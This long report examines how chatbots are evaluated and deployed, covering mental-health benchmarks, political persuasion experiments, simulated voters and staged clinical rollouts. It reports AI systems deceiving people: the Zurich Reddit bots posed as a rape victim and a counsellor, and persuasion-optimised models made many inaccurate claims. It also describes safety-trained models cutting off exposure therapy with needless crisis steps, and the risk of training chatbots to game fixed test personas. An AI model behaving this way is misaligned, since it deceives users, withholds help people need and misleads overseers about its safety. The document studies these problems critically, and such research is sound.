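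All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and trained together on the rubric, so they may have agreed more than clinicians from different organisations would. Spring Health also paid for the study, and every author was an employee with shares in the company. Chatbots score higher on one of the five dimensions if they send people to human care, which Spring Health provides. Sending people to human care is also standard advice in suicide prevention, and the company has published its code and ratings for others to check. Even so, clinicians without a stake in the company should repeat the study.

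Agreement was weaker in SIM-VAIL. The correlation between the judge's ratings and a clinician's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. Weilnhammer and colleagues correctly conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as another clinician, but this is not very reassuring, since a correlation of 0.41 means that one clinician's ratings account for only about 17 per cent of the variation in another's.

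In SAFE-Teen, the judge agreed with the majority of clinicians in 91 per cent of 612 comparisons, but most of these were only about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. On the 58 that involved rating a reply, alpha was 0.66, just below the conventional minimum.

### Whether scores predict what happens to people

Predictive validity is how well a test result predicts what happens to real people. A test with convincing simulated users and an accurate judge could still lack it if the behaviour that clinicians reward doesn't protect anyone. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, nobody has shown that any clinically grounded evaluation of general-purpose chatbots predicts safety or outcomes among high-risk users. Bentley acknowledges that this is also unknown for VERA-MH.

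Comparing harm among the users of high-scoring and low-scoring chatbots may not show whether the scores predict harm, because people choose their own chatbots, and those who use one may be more ill to begin with than those who use another. Even if the users were comparable, a study would need roughly 70 deaths to detect a twofold difference in suicides between two equally large groups. VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL also test something different from the product people use, because both connect directly to the model and bypass features such as pop-up warnings.

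The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives some early evidence on whether the rubrics reward the right things. Every rubric gives credit for referring people to professional or crisis services. Of the people surveyed, 89 per cent had received such a suggestion from a chatbot, and nearly all of them approved of it. But receiving one had no detectable association with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association). The interval, from 0.66 to 1.86, does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. A suggestion to contact a friend, relative or peer was associated with twice the odds of contacting someone the person trusted.

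The survey also casts doubt on how VERA-MH ranks mistakes. The rubric treats robotic, repetitive replies as having low potential for harm. In the survey, people who received more generic or repetitive replies reported worse outcomes, with a correlation of 0.37 after adjusting for distress and suicidal thoughts. One participant wrote that ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it, and that this made them feel worse.

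People at greater risk also had a weaker preference for being shown crisis resources or connected to a human, relative to replies that engaged with them directly. Such help may still benefit them, since people don't always want what would keep them alive. But a simulated user who readily accepts a helpline number may least resemble the people who need it most.

None of this shows cause and effect. Participants were recalling up to a year of conversations, and a person who is getting worse may provoke different replies or remember them differently.

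### When caution interrupts a treatment

In prolonged exposure, an established treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the patient describes a traumatic memory aloud and in detail while the therapist helps them keep their attention on it. Therapists expect the patient to become distressed, because the treatment works partly by showing them that they can bear the memory.

Suppose a man doing this exercise with a chatbot describes the car crash that killed his brother. He is shaking and says he should have been the one to die. The chatbot asks whether he is thinking of killing himself, and he says no. It then tells him he is safe now, asks him to name five objects in the room and gives him a crisis number. A VERA-MH judge would probably rate most of this highly, because the chatbot detected a possible risk, asked about it and pointed to human help. A therapist trained in prolonged exposure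 might well approve of the question, but would object to the chatbot ending the exercise just as it was becoming useful.

Suhas and colleagues found this pattern when they gave four language models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy. All four scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe scenarios three of them scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. The researchers blame safety training, which rewards models for calming people and offering crisis resources. They found a related problem in cognitive behavioural therapy, where patients learn to question distorted thoughts. As the scenarios became more severe, the share of exercises one model completed fell from 92 to 71 per cent.

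The claim that this is "clinically harmful" is a prediction from simulated cases. Three language models scored the replies, and no patient received them. The right reply also depends on the man's situation. If he is in treatment and a therapist is following his progress, the chatbot should probably help him to continue. If he is alone at two in the morning and has never heard of prolonged exposure, stopping may be wise. His messages could be identical in both cases, so a judge cannot tell from the conversation alone which reply is better.

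Belli and colleagues say that VERA-MH measures whether a chatbot is safe, not whether it treats anything effectively. That limit is reasonable for a test, but safety and effectiveness are hard to separate here, because someone who never completes treatment may remain at risk for years. SIM-VAIL's rubric penalises reassurance that encourages people to avoid what they fear, so it might mark down a reply that VERA-MH rewards. Bentley suggests writing separate rubrics for tools with different purposes.

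### Testing before release

Developers of these tests have a strong practical reply to such criticism, which is that many people in crisis already talk to chatbots and an imperfect test before release is better than none. VERA-MH is quick and cheap enough to run on every new model, whereas a study of real outcomes would take years and might finish after the model had been replaced. Weilnhammer and colleagues add that simulation lets researchers study situations that would be unethical to create with real people.

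The reply is convincing when developers use the tests to find failures. If a chatbot describes a suicide method to a simulated user, it could do the same for a real person who writes something similar. Developers can fix that failure without knowing how often it would happen or how realistic the rest of the conversation was.

The argument that an imperfect test is better than none is much less convincing when a company uses a good score to justify a release. VERA-MH's 100 personas are public and fixed, so a developer could train a chatbot to do well with them, although the conversations are new each time. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A chatbot trained to give a crisis number in reply to every sad message might also score better while interrupting more people who needed to keep talking. If the company then relies on the score to offer the chatbot to people it would otherwise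 have turned away, the imperfect test has done more harm than no test. Bentley says that VERA-MH should not serve as a comprehensive certification or replace human oversight.

### Donated conversations and interviews

Researchers can check simulated conversations most directly against real ones. Some ask people to donate their chat logs, and others interview people about their experiences. Varadarajan and colleagues cite both kinds of study, but say that only a small portion cover crises or spirals of delusion.

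Donated logs could improve these tests. Researchers could measure how often people hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them, and adjust the personas to match. They could mix real and simulated conversations and see whether clinicians can tell them apart. Since VERA-MH's judge can grade any conversation, they could also run it on the real ones and check whether it still agrees with clinicians.

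Logs are less useful for testing a new chatbot. If the chatbot's reply differs from the one in the log, the person's next message no longer fits, because it was a response to the logged reply. Driving simulators have the same problem when recorded traffic cannot react to the tested car. The logs are also very private, so researchers need clearer consent than Crisis Text Line obtained from its texters.

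Interviews can show what happened to people after their logs end. Researchers could ask donors a few weeks later whether they had sought help, harmed themselves or felt worse, then compare the answers with the judge's ratings to test predictive validity directly. They would have to compare people who were equally at risk beforehand, because those in the greatest danger tend to raise the hardest subjects and so may receive the worst-rated replies.

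Anyone who died after a conversation would be missing from the interviews. Relatives can sometimes provide the log, and lawsuits over suicides have made parts of a few such conversations public, but these records are too few and unusual to represent everyone who died. A study that relies on survivors will tend to make the most dangerous replies look safer than they are.

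## Experiments on political opinion

People can disagree about whether a chatbot has done any harm by changing someone's political opinion, whereas everyone agrees that a suicide is a harm, even when nobody can tell whether a chatbot contributed to it. If a chatbot persuades a voter to support a higher tax on petrol, a climate campaigner might be pleased, while the owner of a haulage firm might call it manipulation.

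### What counts as harm

Engineers can't use a definition of harm that depends on which side gained, so it is better to ignore the direction of the change. A system then harms political discourse if it leaves people believing something false, if it influences them by a method they would object to if they knew about it, or if it makes a forum less useful to the people who argue there. Campaigns exist to change votes, so a changed vote is not a harm in itself, but it becomes one when the voter was responding to an invented statistic or a fake witness.

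People can disagree about how to apply this definition. They dispute which political claims are false. Some voters would be angry to learn that a program had persuaded them, while others wouldn't care as long as it had told the truth. Lost trust is a particularly difficult case, because users of a forum full of undetected bots may start to doubt one another only when somebody reveals them.

This kind of harm is also hard to attribute to a single conversation. Suppose a chatbot talks to 100,000 voters in the month before an election. Ten per cent of them would have changed their minds about a candidate that month anyway, but 12 per cent do. If the chatbot stopped nobody from changing, it caused 2,000 of the 12,000 changes. The chance that it changed the mind of any given voter among those 12,000 is one in six, and no investigator could establish which voters it influenced in this way.

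Researchers can still measure the total by comparing voters who talked to the chatbot with similar voters who didn't. With about 3,800 people in each group, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 10 per cent and one of 12 per cent. But this experiment would expose some people to influence that might be harmful.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether emotions spread between friends (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). A program classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. Facebook hid each positive post from some users, and each negative post from others, with a probability of between 10 and 90 per cent. Control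 groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

Users who saw fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per thousand. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The researchers argued that even tiny effects mattered on a site as large as Facebook, because they could amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. They didn't measure anybody's mood directly, and their word list would have counted "not happy" as positive.

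The experiment was about emotion, but a company could hide political posts in the same way. The main objection was that nobody had asked the users. The researchers claimed in the paper that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, decided that its rules on human research didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal left the paper in print. Its editor, Verma, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that a private company had no duty to follow the federal rules, but he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent or given people a chance to opt out.

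Kramer, who worked at Facebook, defended the research's purpose in a statement reproduced in FutureFive's *Facebook fights back with official response to 'emotional' study* (2014). The team had wanted to test the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and the results suggested the opposite. But he also apologised and conceded that the benefits might not have justified the anxiety the paper caused, according to Lorenzetti's *Facebook researcher apologizes for toying with users' emotions* (2014).

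Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* recalls that one privacy activist wondered whether the experiment had killed anyone. There is no evidence that it did, but the published averages can't rule it out. The experiment's paper states only one condition for selection, that people used Facebook in English, so the sample presumably included people with depression. A large effect on a few of them would have barely changed an average over hundreds of thousands of people.

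Facebook probably didn't need so many people. The main effect was 0.02 standard deviations. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, each of two groups needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02² ≈ 39,200

people. That makes about 78,000 volunteers, roughly a ninth of the number Facebook used without asking.

### AI comments on Reddit

In an experiment directly about opinions, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, from November 2024 to March 2025. They used accounts that looked like ordinary users. On the forum, people post a view they hold and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a symbol called a delta.

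According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 draft replies to each post. Another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account published the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. Some drafts used only the text of the post. For others, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. A third set came from a model trained on earlier replies that had won deltas.

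The personalised replies won deltas 18 per cent of the time, the general ones 17 per cent and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent. Human replies won them 3 per cent of the time. Because the human figure includes careless replies, the researchers also compared their results with those of individual users. The personalised replies did better than 98 per cent of the forum's experienced persuaders.

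These results are weaker than they look. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped 583 that had since disappeared. This could bias the rates if posts were more likely to stay up when the poster had changed their mind. A delta also shows only that somebody said their view had changed, in a forum that encourages people to concede, and the summary reports no later check on their opinions. Profiling the posters was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but it made no detectable difference to the rates.

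The AI accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The delta rates therefore combine the effects of good arguments and false testimony. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the researchers told the language model in its instructions that the users had consented.

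The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), they said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also complained that the team had switched to personalised arguments without a new ethics review, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, the experiment has damaged the forum even for members who never read the AI-generated comments.

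The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university at first defended the project, calling its insights important and its risks minimal. It then emerged that the researchers had not followed the ethics committee's recommendations, as Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised stricter reviews.

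Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The team decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The experiment harmed the forum's members, and the public got only a short preliminary summary from it.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users, whereas the Zurich accounts posted in public but didn't learn from the replies. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within about a day, after it had posted racial slurs. Henderson and colleagues attribute the slurs to the content Tay had learned from. Some users had set out to corrupt it, and a developer whose system learns in public risks letting hostile users choose the training data.

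### Persuading volunteers

Researchers have since found almost exactly as many volunteers as Facebook would have needed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants read a consent form explaining that they might talk to an AI model, then rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and everyone rated the statement again.

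The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. For GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. The best strategy was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. Information about the individual volunteer added less than half a point, which agrees with the Zurich result.

The study also found that some methods of making models more persuasive made them less accurate. The researchers trained a program on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a volunteer's mind most, and used it to choose among a model's draft replies. With open-source models, this made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when its instructions stressed facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under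 other instructions. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

A system rewarded for agreement can therefore become less truthful. Researchers discovered this with people who had agreed to take part, but the experiment still did some harm. The models made 466,769 checkable claims, of which about 19 per cent were mostly inaccurate, so the volunteers received about 89,000 false or misleading claims. The researchers debriefed everyone at the end, but part of the effect remained a month later, so the debriefing can't have fully undone it.

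In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 volunteers. AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters. In a separate test, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

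The advantage seems to come from how much AI can write. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Volunteers were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly volunteers felt their partner had lied or made things up.

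These volunteers gave informed consent, but the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or a program. The paper's main text describes no debriefing. In September 2026 the team resurveyed 2,782 people from the opinion experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

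### From a survey to a campaign

Survey participants have agreed to a conversation and are paid for it, whereas most people who get a message from a campaign can ignore it. Suppose a party's chatbot writes to a million voters and 2 per cent of them talk to it for as long as the volunteers did. If those voters respond as the volunteers did, the average shift across the million is 0.02 × 12.9, or about a quarter of a point. After ten months it is 0.02 × 1.9, or about 0.04 points. Some elections are that close, and the chatbot could write again every week. But the 2 per cent is an invented figure, and researchers can't measure the real one by surveying people who have already agreed to talk.

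Volunteers may also differ from everyone else. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage held across most of the groups they examined, but all of those groups consisted of volunteers. Real campaigns also have opponents, so voters may hear the other side the same evening.

Opinions about well-known candidates seem to be harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump shifted American volunteers' preferences by about 2.9 points out of 100. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, around 10 points, perhaps because American voters had already heard so much about Harris and Trump. Using chatbots on both sides also protected the election to some extent, since any votes they changed should have roughly cancelled out.

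Piccardi and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment, which *Science* published in 2025. They recruited 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, who agreed to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. For ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic actions. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and up for others. Seeing fewer of them made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had roughly the opposite effect.

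This design avoids much of the artificiality that surveys are criticized for, because the posts, the accounts and the users' reasons for opening X were real. The researchers also didn't need the company's permission. But the participants knew they were in a study, and ten days is too short to show how a person or a platform changes over years.

### Simulated voters

Researchers can avoid influencing anybody by using language models in place of voters. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to American election surveys and asked it how each would vote. The overall results came close to the real ones. Bisbee and colleagues got less encouraging results in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), when they asked ChatGPT to answer as survey respondents would about their feelings towards political and social groups. The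 averages were about right, but the answers varied much less than people's do, and they changed with the wording of the instructions and the month of the test.

Language models simulate a person's survey answers better when they have more background on that person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use the interviews to answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

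A campaign's effect depends on how people change, which is harder to predict than what they currently think. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 but tended to overestimate their size. A simulation may therefore be able to identify the more persuasive of two messages while exaggerating the effect of each. Most of these experiments also used short texts, and small errors have more chance to grow in a long conversation.

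Larooij and Törnberg simulated a social network in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). Their simulated users could post, repost and follow one another. Echo chambers formed, a few accounts gained most of the attention and extreme voices spread further, even though the network had no algorithm promoting provocative posts. The result suggests that changing a platform's algorithm might not fix these problems. But the language model behind the simulated users was trained on a great deal of writing about social media, so they may behave like partisans on Twitter because people have described partisans that way.

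Simulated voters are easier to check than simulated patients in crisis. Researchers could rerun the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues with simulated volunteers and see whether the same arguments change their opinions by the same amount. This would test predictive validity without exposing more people to the arguments. A major weakness of simulated voters is that they read every message and always reply, so researchers can't use them to estimate how many people would close the window when a campaign messages them, or how many members would leave a forum after learning about the bots.

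### The argument for covert experiments

The Zurich team's defence amounts to an argument that only a covert study can show real effects:

1. To protect the public, we need to know how persuasive AI affects people in ordinary life.
2. People who know they are in a study respond differently, and people who volunteer differ from those who don't.
3. Simulated people can't replace them, because checking a simulation requires data on real effects.
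4. The knowledge is valuable enough to outweigh the wrong of experimenting on people without their consent.

Therefore researchers should sometimes run such experiments in secret.

The need to know how AI affects political opinion is hard to dispute. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, and refusing to study the effects wouldn't stop them.

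It is less clear how much awareness distorts the results. The Reddit experiment couldn't measure this because it had no comparison group of people who knew. Where its findings overlap with those from volunteers, they mostly agree: AI persuaded better than most people, and personal information added little. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that volunteers who were only saying what researchers wanted to hear would be unlikely to show an effect months later. Differences between volunteers and everyone else are a more serious problem, and recruiting more volunteers won't remove them.

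Even so, researchers can ask people to consent to an experiment without telling them when it will happen. Facebook could have asked users in January whether they would accept a small, unannounced change to their feeds at some point that year. By June, most of those who agreed would probably have stopped looking for it. This would reduce the effect of awareness but not the effect of volunteering, since some people would have refused.

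A forum's moderators can't consent for every member, but they can say what members are likely to accept. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView had helped other researchers who asked first. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, so the test exposed no members to a bot. As with donated chat logs, though, researchers using this method can't see how the original poster would have answered a new argument.

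Simulations don't need covertly collected data either. The feed experiment on X measured effects on people using their own accounts, and its results could be used to check a simulated network, though they would be a weaker check on how people react to an undisclosed bot.

The claim that the knowledge outweighs the wrong is the weakest part of the argument. Under the definition given earlier, influencing people by a method they would object to harms political discourse, so the Reddit experiment did some of the damage it was meant to help prevent. The experiment also didn't closely resemble a hostile campaign. Its targets had asked for opposing arguments, and a researcher read every comment before it was posted. A propagandist would approach people who hadn't asked and wouldn't screen out harmful messages.

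In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Reddit experiment unethical but still want researchers to run experiments openly. Researchers could, for example, work with a campaign that already plans to send voters messages labeled as AI-written. The campaign could choose at random which voters receive them, and researchers could count how many reply and, where turnout records are public, how many vote. This would supply the missing figure for how many people engage, including people who would never join a survey. It wouldn't show how people respond when they don't know that a program is writing to them. Measuring that in people who would refuse any such experiment would mean experimenting on them without their consent.

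## Exposing people in stages

Simulated patients, old records and survey volunteers leave some questions open, such as whether a doctor will act on a warning or how a car will behave with nobody at the wheel. To answer them, developers have to let the system affect real people. They can limit the harm by removing the protections around the system one at a time, usually in this order:

1. In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while engineers record its output, and nobody acts on it. Engineers who work on cars call this shadow mode.
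2. In supervised use, the output reaches people, but a human can block or correct it.
3. In a randomised trial with a stopping rule, chance decides who gets the system, and the trial ends early if one group is doing clearly worse.
4. In a narrow release, the system works without constant supervision, but only in its operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and users for which a regulator or the developer has cleared it.

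Developers often combine these stages, for example by supervising the system during a randomised trial.

### Silent trials

A silent trial measures how well a system handles current cases, with the hospital's own machines, missing entries and delays. It can reveal a distribution shift that testing on a tidy set of old records would miss, and it shows how often the system would raise an alarm.

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, built a silent mode into AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's electronic notes during a visit. The tool shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones, and red for dangerous ones, in a pop-up the clinician has to acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians and ran it silently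 for the rest.

At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good, so clinicians who could see them were often missing or ignoring them. Penda then sped up the software, coached the clinicians and told each one how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40 per cent in the silent group. A silent trial alone would have shown that the warnings were good without revealing that people would disregard them.

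A silent trial also cannot show what happens when somebody follows the system's advice, and neither can old records or donated chat logs. If a program recommends a litre of fluid and the doctor gives two, the hospital learns only how the patient did on two litres.

Patients in a silent trial get their usual care, so the system's mistakes can't hurt them. But when the system detects a danger, their clinicians don't see the alert. In Penda's silent group, a young adult came in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. AI Consult recorded several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician saw none of them, and the patient died. Korom and colleagues judge that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care. A hospital runs a tool silently because it doesn't yet know which alerts to trust, but it could still ask a senior clinician to read the most serious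 ones within minutes.

Showing clinicians the alerts did not reliably solve the problem. In the group whose clinicians had the tool, an infant with a fever and low oxygen died after the tool had recommended oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

### Supervised use

In supervised use, developers can measure how people respond to a system's output and how often a human has to correct it. Patients, passengers and bystanders bear the risk that the supervisor will miss a mistake. This stage can't show how the system would perform without supervision, and it may not reveal mistakes that the supervisor doesn't recognise.

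Two reviews of an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice when clinicians asked for it, reached very different results. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough information to assess. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8 per cent. If that had been the true rate in Penda's audit, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. The two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards, although the tool or the way clinicians used it may also have changed between the reviews.

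The clinicians' final notes contained 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations, so their review stopped fewer than half. In another 118 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was not in the final version. The tool may well have prevented more harm than it caused, but these counts don't show how serious each risk was.

In driving, the supervisor is a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and takes over when the software makes a mistake. The main objection is that people pay less attention when they watch a mostly reliable machine, as in the 2018 Uber crash. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert safety driver fails to correct one in 1,000 of them. The car then crashes once every million miles. If engineers improve the software until it makes a dangerous mistake only every 100,000 miles, but the driver gets bored and misses one in ten, the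 car still crashes once every million miles.

These numbers are invented, and attention may not fall that far in practice. But a good record with safety drivers doesn't prove that a car is ready to drive without them. In the example, removing the driver would make crashes ten times as frequent. Engineers need to count the driver's interventions as well as the crashes, and work out what each intervention prevented. A company can also protect the driver's attention with shorter shifts, a second operator and cameras that someone checks.

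### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot for people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in a supervised randomised trial. Before the trial, they had found the worst failures of earlier versions by talking to them. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, the first version was trained on posts from peer support sites. When a researcher told it they were depressed, it replied that it wanted its life to be over. The next version was trained on transcripts of psychotherapy training videos and tended to trace every problem to a parent. The team then spent three years writing its own training examples with the help of more than 100 people.

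The trial enrolled 210 adults. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 of them used Therabot and 104 were on a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily reminders to use the chatbot for four weeks and could keep using it for another four. Symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more in the Therabot group than on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks, according to a summary of Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*.

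Among participants with depression who used Therabot, symptoms fell by 51 per cent, and many participants with moderate anxiety improved to mild. The 51 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's effect because some people get better without treatment. Only the difference from the waiting list can be credited to Therabot. The psychiatrist John Torous objected in The Star that the comparison group received no treatment, so ChatGPT or even a game of Tetris might have helped as much. Nick Jacobson, the senior researcher, replied that most people with these conditions are not in treatment anyway. He is right that no treatment is a realistic comparison, but the trial can't show which part of using Therabot helped.

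Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice. Participants who used the chatbot sent it about 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in all. If it answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000.

Accounts differ on when the staff read the replies. The Star states that a human reviewed every message before Therabot sent it. Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025), a blog's repost of a news report, says that clinicians examined all the replies and contacted participants after inappropriate ones. The 13 corrections fit the blog's version better, since staff would not need to correct a reply with the participant if they had intercepted it. Reading replies after they are sent can limit harm but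 not prevent it. In either case, the trial tested a chatbot with staff behind it, so it did not test what would happen if a company offered Therabot to millions of people without that staff.

The trial was also far too small to measure suicide risk. Suppose one in 1,000 people like these participants would normally die by suicide in a year. Following 106 people for eight weeks gives about 16 years of observation, so the expected number of deaths is 0.016. If Therabot had made suicide a hundred times as likely, the expected number would have been 1.6, with a one in five chance of no deaths. Detecting a doubling of the risk takes about 70 deaths, which at these rates would require following some 300,000 people for eight weeks. The trial also excluded people at high risk, which made it safer but meant there was even less evidence about them.

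### Stopping rules

A randomised trial can begin in equipoise, with experts uncertain which treatment is better, and lose it as the results arrive. A stopping rule sets out in advance which results will end the trial early. An independent board usually applies the rule, because researchers who hope their system works may be slow to see that it doesn't.

Suppose a company randomly gives half of its users a new chatbot and half the old one. Whenever a user has a serious incident, such as a suicide attempt, the board notes which chatbot they had. If the two are equally safe, each incident is like the toss of a fair coin. The board checks the count after 8, 16 and 24 incidents, and stops the trial if the new chatbot accounts for at least this many:

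| Incidents so far | Stop if the new chatbot has | Chance of this if both are equally safe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 or more | 3.5% |
| 16 | 12 or more | 3.8% |
| 24 | 17 or more | 3.2% |

Each check has less than a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm, but the board stops the trial if any of the three raises one, so the total chance is 7.3 per cent. This is less than the sum of the three chances because a trial with a bad count at 8 incidents often still has one at 16. More checks would raise the total. With five evenly spaced checks, each at the usual 5 per cent level, the total chance of a false alarm is about 14 per cent. A board that kept checking forever at that level would eventually stop almost any trial.

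The board can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence at the early checks. If it stops the trial only when the new version's users account for 8 out of 8 incidents, 13 out of 16 or 17 out of 24, the total chance of a false alarm falls to 3.7 per cent, but a dangerous chatbot may run for longer. If the new version doubles the risk, two incidents in three will come from its users. The original rule would then stop the trial at the first check 20 per cent of the time, and the stricter rule only 4 per cent. Even by the 24th incident, the stricter rule would have stopped the trial only 44 per cent of the time.

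A board can reasonably accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit, because stopping a safe chatbot by mistake delays something useful, while failing to stop a dangerous one lets more people get hurt. Participants in the worse group bear the risk, and no rule can protect those whose incidents supply the evidence for stopping.

### AI Consult's two studies

Penda's 2025 rollout covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. For a random sample of 5,666 visits, 108 physicians rated the notes without knowing whether the clinician had seen AI Consult's alerts. During the main seven weeks, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reported differences imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 per cent of visits with the tool and 35 per cent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 and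 57 per cent.

Those are very high error rates. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that these rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the apparent benefit. The physicians also agreed only fairly well with one another on whether a visit contained an error. They judged the care from the notes, but clinicians using AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

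Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call.

A stricter test of AI Consult's effect on patients' health followed almost immediately. From April to July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or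 being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

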